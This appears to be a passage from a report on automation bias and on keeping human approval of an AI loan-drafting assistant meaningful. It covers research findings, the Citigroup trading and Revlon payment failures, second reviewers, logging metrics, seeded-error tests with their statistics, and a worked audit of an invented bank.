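Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. The clearest numbers come from a 2023 medical study in the journal *Radiology*, in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The senior accountants in Choi and Xie's study fit the same pattern, and Chen and colleagues found that loan officers contributed less when they had no experience of the borrower's industry.

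Findings about prediction apply less directly to a language model that drafts assessments. The studies of risk scores gave people one number and a few facts. A draft assessment gives its reader claims to check, but also a fluent argument for accepting them. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues covers that kind of work, though errors researchers plant may be easier or harder to spot than those a current model makes.

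Better models may also make each review less effective. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images of luggage for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Suppose the bank's assistant improves, so that 1% of files contain a material error instead of 4%, and the officers' catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. Missed errors still drop from 32 a month to 12, but the average review now saves only $24, less than the $45 it costs.

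### Two approval failures at Citigroup

Neither of Citigroup's best-known approval failures involved generative AI, but both show how a person can approve something they would never have agreed to.

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citi's London brokerage wanted to sell shares worth $58 million. According to the May 2024 final notice from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK markets regulator, the trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, which created an order worth $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down. Citi's software blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Two regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total.

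The trader would have learned more from a single line stating that the order was worth $444 billion than from the 711 warnings. Before the sale began, only the control that the trader could not override stopped anything. If the invented bank holds files whose debts don't match the credit report, officers should not be able to dismiss that hold either. The bank should also remove minor warnings from the approval screen, because officers who have to dismiss ten notices about date formats on every file will probably dismiss the one about a missing debt too.

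Three people missed the error in the second failure. In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It sent nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. Under what Citi called its "six-eye" approval process, one contractor entered the payment, a second checked it, and a Citi manager approved it, according to the February 2021 opinion of the federal district court in New York.

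The software could process the interest only as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, so staff had to redirect the principal to an internal account. That required changing three settings, but all three people believed that changing one was enough. They then saw a warning that money would leave the bank, which they expected because the interest was due to go out. The warning did not give the amount. Citi discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Citi regained its right to the money only when an appeals court ruled in its favour in 2022.

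A fourth reviewer with the same understanding of the software would not have helped. Each reviewer checked that the settings matched what they all believed to be correct, and none checked the total about to be sent. Someone who knew nothing about the settings could have caught the error by comparing that total with the expected $7.8 million.

### Remedies for weak review

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer makes people less likely to accept that answer, whether it is right or wrong. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people judged meals with help from a simulated AI. Making participants decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though participants liked the most effective designs least. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, those who recorded a provisional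 answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right.

That drawback is smaller if the officer first checks the facts, as the bank's specification requires, instead of making a full judgement. The officer can settle a disagreement about a debt by looking at the credit report, but an officer who has already decided to refuse a loan may defend that decision against a good argument.

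*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people check court files in cases where the defendant has not responded. The tool links to the evidence for each legal requirement, such as proof that the defendant agreed to the debt. In a sample of 204, reviewers with the tool were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it. Most of the improvement was in precision, the share of their findings that were right. Recall, the measure closest to a catch rate, improved less.

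An experiment with AI reviewers suggests why easy access to sources matters. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a model on drafts that each contained one wrong financial figure, and let it look up one line of the company's statements at a time. The model caught none of the errors without a lookup, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. The paper cautions that these results are not direct evidence about people. But people also can't catch a copied figure that disagrees with its source unless they look at the source or already know the correct figure.

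Links lead only to the evidence the assistant used. If it missed a debt, no link will lead the officer to it, so links can't replace the full credit report on the officer's screen.

*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment on loan evaluation by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. This seems to conflict with the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where a warning about bias did not help. One possible reason is that the professionals in the Centre's experiment had little to examine beyond six facts about each applicant. In follow-up interviews, some of them also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and for feedback on whether they had been right.

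Incentives can have some of the same effect. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began explicitly counting defaults when it evaluated its officers. Chen and colleagues found that officers then made better use of extra information, and that most of the harmful effects of targets and personal ties shrank. But complexity and tiredness harmed decisions more than before, perhaps because the new policy demanded more thought. A bank that holds officers responsible for their decisions also needs to give them enough time to decide.

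### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two officers review every file, and each catches 60% of material errors. Each misses 40%. If their misses are independent, meaning that one officer's miss says nothing about whether the other will miss the same error, both miss

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

of the errors. Together they catch 84%.

Misses are rarely independent, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half the errors are easy, and each officer catches 90% of them. The other half are hard, and each officer catches 30%. Each officer still catches 60% overall. Together they miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, which is 25% of all errors, so they catch 75%. If both officers always miss the same errors, as the three people did with the Revlon payment, the second officer catches nothing the first missed.

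Adding a second officer can reduce the number of errors caught if each relies on the other and reads less carefully. For example, one careful officer might catch 60% of errors. If the catch rate of each falls to 35% in a pair, and their misses are independent, together they catch 58%.

The table uses the invented bank's figures: 80 material errors a month, a $6,000 loss per error, and 2,000 second reviews at $45 each.

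| Two officers' misses | Errors caught together | Change from one officer | Net effect of the second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 84% | 19 more | Gains $25,200 |
| Partly shared, because some errors are hard | 75% | 12 more | Loses $18,000 |
| Identical | 60% | None | Loses $90,000 |
| Independent, but both officers relax | 58% | 2 fewer | Loses $100,800 |

A second review of only the 500 high-risk files would cost $22,500. If the two reviewers miss some of the same errors, the second review would catch about ten more of the 65 errors in those files, saving $58,500.

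The bank can make the two officers less likely to miss the same errors by giving them different tasks. One could read the assessment with its sources, while the other lists debts from the credit report without seeing the assessment. The second officer should finish before seeing the first one's approval.

An AI system could also be the second reviewer. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could take up much of an officer's day. If these results hold for loan files, an AI reviewer would be useful for finding wrong figures but less reliable for finding the missed loan.

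### Whether human oversight legitimises flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight and argued that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, as his experiments with Chen suggested. He also argued that the policies do harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt an algorithm that would otherwise be unacceptable. When the algorithm fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

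Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review both before the agency adopted the system. He does not propose removing people from the process.

In a field experiment at a large European savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*) compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice on which a human banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, and it made customers more likely to follow it. They benefited because the advice was good, but the same trust in bad advice would have increased their losses.

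The main reply to Green is that a reviewer can have information the model lacks. The suppliers in Costello and colleagues' study had dealt with their customers for years, and the Chinese loan officers could ask an applicant about a lawsuit. Removing people from those decisions would have lost that information. Green's evidence also comes mostly from prediction tasks, where a person has to predict better than a model using the same facts. A reviewer doesn't need that skill to check whether a draft left out a debt, although people often do this badly too, as shown by the managers who missed more than half the planted errors.

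The reply is convincing only for reviewers who have extra information, or the time and access to check the sources. Many approval steps provide neither. An officer with 18 minutes per file and no contact with the applicant is much like the reviewer Green describes, and will be blamed for missing a debt they had little chance of finding. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable for a private bank as well as a government agency. Before the invented bank relies on its officers to make the assistant safe, it should plant errors in a few dozen past files and count how many the officers find.

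## Checking that approvals remain substantive

Suppose the invented bank plants errors in past files before launch. Its officers find 60% of them, and the head of lending signs the specification. A year later, the officers have seen 24,000 assessments, most of them correct, and two officers have left, so the test is now weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviews.

Whoever has to judge the boundary at this point, such as an internal auditor or a new head of lending, can take six steps.

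1. List every current use of the assistant's output and compare the list with the permitted uses in the specification.
2. In a test copy of the loan system, try to get past the gate. Save a decision without approval, with an approval for an older draft, and as an officer who earns commission on the loan.
3. Read the approval logs for the last three months.
4. Have someone rebuild the key figures in a random sample of files from the original records, without seeing the drafts, to measure how often the assistant is wrong.
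5. Run a seeded-error test, which plants deliberate errors among real files and intercepts them before anyone can act on them.
6. Classify the assistant by how its reviewers behave, and give each fault a remedy, an owner and a date.

If any attempt in step 2 succeeds, the bank should fix the gate before reading the logs, because some decisions may have bypassed it and left no approval record.

### What to log and how to read it

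The specification requires a record of who approved each draft, when, which sources they opened, what they corrected and why they made their decision. To interpret that record later, the bank also needs the draft as the officer first saw it and the number of files in the officer's queue at the time. The suggestions for monitoring generative AI in FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) include storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and regularly checking outputs for errors or bias. IMDA says that nobody should be able to delete the records of an agent's failures.

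| Measure | Reassuring sign | Why it can mislead | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to approve | Most reviews take about 30 minutes | A file can sit open over lunch, and an experienced officer can be both quick and careful | The number of debts and statements in the file, since complex files should take longer |
| Edits | Officers often change the draft | They may be changing only the wording | Edits to figures, reasons and recommendations, counted separately |
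| Override rate | Officers reject some recommendations | A low rate can mean a good assistant or inattentive officers, and a high one can mean arbitrary decisions | The assistant's error rate in rebuilt files |
| Evidence opened | Officers open the bank statements | They may not read them, or may look for the wrong thing | The catch rate for errors that only those statements reveal |
| Quality of sampled reviews | A second person agrees with the officer | The second person may miss the same error or defer to the first | A review by someone who has not seen the officer's decision |

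The override rate is the easiest measure to misread. With the figures used earlier, officers should correct about 48 files a month. If the log shows only six corrections, the assistant may have improved so much that only ten files contain an error, or it may still make 80 errors, of which the officers now catch 7.5%.

The bank can find out which explanation is right by rebuilding a sample of files and comparing the machine's measured error rate with the override rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends the same comparison. If an officer has approved 300 files without a correction, and about 12 contained errors, the officer is almost certainly not checking.

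A log of opened documents doesn't record what the reviewer checked for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults, so they missed defects that gave no outward sign but still felt confident. A loan officer can do the same by opening every statement and confirming only that the name and dates match.

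Averages can also hide a group of files that nobody reviews. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers said hiring managers had to review candidates' scores before selecting anyone. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. In those cases, managers rubber-stamped the score or did not intervene. The bank should therefore examine every measure separately for recommended approvals and recommended refusals, for each officer, and for each level of difficulty.

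Spot checks can measure approval but cannot replace it, because they leave the other decisions unchecked. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* explains that, under the ICO's draft, human involvement counts as meaningful only if a person assesses every decision about an individual.

### Singapore's practices against automation bias

IMDA revised its framework for AI agents in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, adding more ways to guard against automation bias. In the revised version (1.5), IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. The table compares how these and the framework's other main practices would apply to the loan assistant.

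| Practice | What it helps with | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Track override rates and response times | Noticing a sudden fall in either | The bank must measure the assistant's accuracy separately |
| Look for reviewers whose decisions differ from their colleagues' | Finding one officer who has stopped checking | If most officers rubber-stamp, the careful one stands out |
| Train reviewers to recognise common failures | Showing officers where to look | Training does not give them more time |
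| Use reviewers with expertise in the subject | Avoiding approval by people who can't judge the output | Experts still miss errors |
| Require written reasons in high-risk cases, for approval and rejection alike | Making approval take as much work as rejection | Officers can paste the same sentence into every file |
| Keep approval requests short, and show the risk or a confidence score | Reducing fatigue from long logs | A short request can leave out a debt, and stated confidence is often wrong |

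Training is most useful when it covers specific failures. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, teaches recruiters that its agents can misread unusual career paths. The bank could likewise teach its officers that the assistant handles seasonal income badly. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain what it did, so officers should check the draft against the records even if the reasoning looks sound.

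The advice to keep approval requests short suits an agent that asks permission to run a command. In lending, the request can be short only if the full credit report is shown alongside it.

All these practices either improve the conditions for review or are ways to detect signs that it has weakened. IMDA's suggested ways of auditing oversight do not include measuring how many errors reviewers catch.

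### Seeded-error tests

For about 20 years, airports have measured how often baggage screeners catch threats. Software adds images of fictional threats to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, records whether the screener reports each one, and immediately tells the screener the result. A bank can do something similar with loan files.

1. **Collect real errors.** List the mistakes the assistant actually makes, using officers' corrections, complaints and rebuilt files.
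2. **Build the test files.** Copy closed applications, change the identifying details and put one error in each draft. Leave the source documents correct so that a careful officer could find the error. Add some copies with no planted error to count false alarms.
3. **Set up the interception.** Enter each test file in a register that officers can't see. When an officer approves one, the loan system must save no decision, send no letter and request no credit search. Try this with a dummy file first.
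4. **Mix the files into the normal queue.** Assign them at random across officers, days and times.
5. **Score the result.** Count an error as caught only if the officer corrects it or withholds approval because of it. Refusing the loan for some other reason does not count.
6. **Give feedback and clean up.** Tell the officer the result the same day. Remove the test file from the bank's statistics and from any data used to improve the assistant.

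Copies of closed applications are safer than altered drafts of live ones because no applicant is waiting for the result. If the interception fails, the decision goes to a fictional trader, so the fault still needs fixing but does not harm a real applicant.

Choosing the errors is the hardest part. Litvak created a taxonomy of 62 types of error before planting any in papers, but AI reviewers found the first set so easily that the test could not distinguish between the reviewers. To make good errors, Litvak had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. For the bank, that means removing a debt from some drafts as well as changing digits in others.

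The mix of planted errors also affects the catch rate. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), an AI system called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer caught about 53% of planted numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 9% of citation errors. Most of the systems in the study also caught more blatant errors than subtle ones. The study tested AI reviewers, but a bank could also raise its human officers' score by planting easier errors. It should match the mix to the errors found in rebuilt files and keep it stable across the tests it compares.

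Fifty test files a month would take 25 hours to review and make up about 2.5% of the officers' queue, which is within the range airports use. They would raise the share of files with an error from 4% to about 6%. People tend to find more errors when errors are common, so a single burst of tests may overstate the usual catch rate. Spreading the tests out gives a fairer measure and may also keep officers more alert on real files.

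### Reading a result of 30 out of 50

Suppose officers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, a catch rate of 60%. With so few errors, luck could have moved the result several points either way. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.6, n is the number of errors, 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 46% to 72%.

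That is precise enough for some decisions. With the earlier cost of $45 per review and loss of $6,000 per error, a review pays for itself at an error rate of 1.6% if officers catch 46% of errors, and at 1.0% if they catch 72%. The assistant's error rate is 4%, so review is worthwhile at any catch rate in that range. But the bank can't tell from this test whether the catch rate has slipped from 65% to 55%. With 200 errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

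The total can also hide a weakness in catching one type of error. Suppose the 50 errors were 30 wrong figures and 20 missing debts, and officers caught 24 of the wrong figures and six of the missing debts. They caught 80% of the wrong figures but only 30% of the missing debts. If the test had contained ten wrong figures and 40 missing debts, the same officers would have caught about 40% of the errors overall instead of 60%.

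Officers may not be the only safeguard. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of seeded flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. Suppose the bank's software stops 20 of 50 errors and officers catch 18 of the remaining 30. The officers catch 60% of the errors that reach them, and 12 of the original 50, or 24%, get past both checks. The bank needs both figures, because if the software check stopped working, more errors would get through but the officers' rate would not change.

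### Fairness to the officers

A test of 50 errors split among seven officers gives each about seven. An officer who catches 60% of errors in the long run has roughly a 10% chance of catching two or fewer out of seven. If all seven officers are equally good, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will have such an alarmingly low score in any given month.

A paper on airport screeners, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, similarly recommends combining data over time, using a large and representative set of threats, and allowing for how hard each image is. The bank should publish monthly results only for the team as a whole. It should look at an individual's results only after a year or more, mainly to decide on training or workload.

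The bank should also tell officers that the tests exist, what they measure and who sees the results, without revealing which files are tests. Hsu and colleagues say the tests need labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. Punishment would also make the results less useful, because officers who fear it have a reason to warn each other about test files or reject anything unusual.

### Classifying the assistant by what reviewers do

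Hsu and colleagues class a nominal T2 system as T3, whatever its settings, if approvals are consistently reflexive. Even an independent assessor would need the bank's own approval logs to establish that they are.

Under the new label, T3, the loan assistant has to meet different tests. Hsu and colleagues measure whether the triggers for asking a person's help fire at the right time, how soon the person responds and how soon they have competent control. The assistant would do badly on these tests because it can send a file to a senior officer when a figure is missing, but no trigger fires when it has overlooked a debt. The bank therefore has to restore real review or build controls that don't depend on it.

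Hsu and colleagues state the rule for T2, but the same reasoning applies to simpler drafting tools. A relationship manager might use an AI assistant to draft client emails, which would normally be T1. If the log shows that she sends 98% of them unchanged within five seconds, the tool is effectively writing to clients. The bank should first check a sample, because routine emails such as meeting confirmations may need no changes. It should then apply the controls it would require if the tool sent the emails itself, such as limits on subjects and recipients.

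The rule's main weakness is that nobody knows where to set its thresholds. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds need testing in real firms. They list as open questions which log patterns indicate careful review and whether seeded tests predict how people handle unusual real cases. Until these questions have better answers, a bank should not reclassify a system based on response times alone. A low catch rate together with very short reviews is much stronger evidence for reclassifying it.

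*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that when people would have so many outputs to approve that they would rubber-stamp them, a firm can be better off letting the machine act within set limits and auditing a sample of its actions. This makes sense for actions that are easy to reverse, such as sorting alerts, but not for loan refusals.

### What should reopen the boundary

The specification already lists changes that void it, and what the bank has to retest depends on the kind of change. A new model version may make different mistakes, so the bank has to rebuild a sample of files and update its seeded errors. A new tool may give the assistant new powers, so the bank has to test its permissions again. A new data source can introduce errors that officers have never seen. If a new group of users joins, such as staff at a newly acquired bank, the existing catch rate does not apply to them. A new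 downstream use may move the point of reliance ahead of the officer's review.

IMDA groups such triggers into technical, environmental, performance and regulatory changes. The performance group matters most here, because the officers can change while the software stays the same. The bank needs to set a threshold before it sees the results. Suppose it reopens the boundary whenever officers catch 23 or fewer of 50 seeded errors. If their true catch rate is still 60%, this happens by chance about 3% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 45%, one test detects the drop only about six times in ten, so the bank should also follow the trend over several months.

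The bank can sometimes reopen the boundary without stopping the assistant. If the catch rate falls, the bank can first reduce the number of files per officer and repeat the test. If a program has started using the recommendation without approval, the bank should disconnect the program that day.

### An audit of the loan assistant

An internal auditor examines the bank's assistant a year after launch. The list of uses matches the specification, and every attempt to save a decision without a valid approval fails. The median review takes 22 minutes, which looks reasonable. In the latest seeded test, described above, reviewers caught 30 of 50 errors. The auditor then finds two faults.

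First, officers overlook most debts that are missing from the assistant's list. They caught only six of 20 in the test, although the credit report was on screen every time, according to the log. The auditor opens the other 14 files and finds that the screen shows eight accounts at a time. In 12 of those files, the missing debt was on the second page, and the officers had compared the assistant's list with only the first.

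To fix this, the head of lending has the screen changed within a month. It will list every open account in the credit report, and the officer must match each one to a debt in the draft or record why it doesn't count. Until then, a second employee lists the debts from the full credit report for each high-risk file. The bank also uses software to check the past year's approved loans for borrowers whose debts it missed. It then plants 50 new omissions in drafts over two months and requires officers to catch at least 40. Catching 40 would put the catch rate between about 67% and 89%, clearly better than before.

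The auditor finds the second fault by separating recommended refusals from recommended approvals. Officers spend a median of 26 minutes on a recommended approval but two minutes on a recommended refusal. They open the bank statements for 91% of recommended approvals and 12% of recommended refusals. They overturn six of the 600 recommended refusals each month. The seeded test could not have revealed this because the bank, worried mainly about bad loans, had planted all 50 errors in files recommended for approval.

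Short reviews would matter less if the assistant's refusals were nearly always right, so the auditor has analysts rebuild 200 refused files without seeing the drafts. They find a material error in eight, or 4%. At that rate, about 24 of the 600 refusals each month contain a material error, and officers catch at most a quarter of them. Given the sample size, the error rate could be as low as 2%, but officers would still catch no more than half of the errors.

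The auditor classifies the assistant as T3 for refusals and T2 for approvals. The bank now sends a refusal only after an officer has properly reviewed the file, and it hides the assistant's recommendation until the officer has recorded whether the applicant can afford the loan. At 30 minutes each, 600 reviews take 300 hours a month instead of 20, so the bank needs about two more officers. It also reviews the past year's refusals, starting with debt ratios just above the 40% limit, and offers to reconsider the application of anyone it wrongly refused.

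From the next month, half the seeded errors go into files recommended for refusal, and the head of lending receives separate figures for those files and for the rest. The bank can hire the two officers or take fewer applications. If it does neither, it has to rewrite the specification to treat refusals as automated decisions, with the legal safeguards that apply to them.
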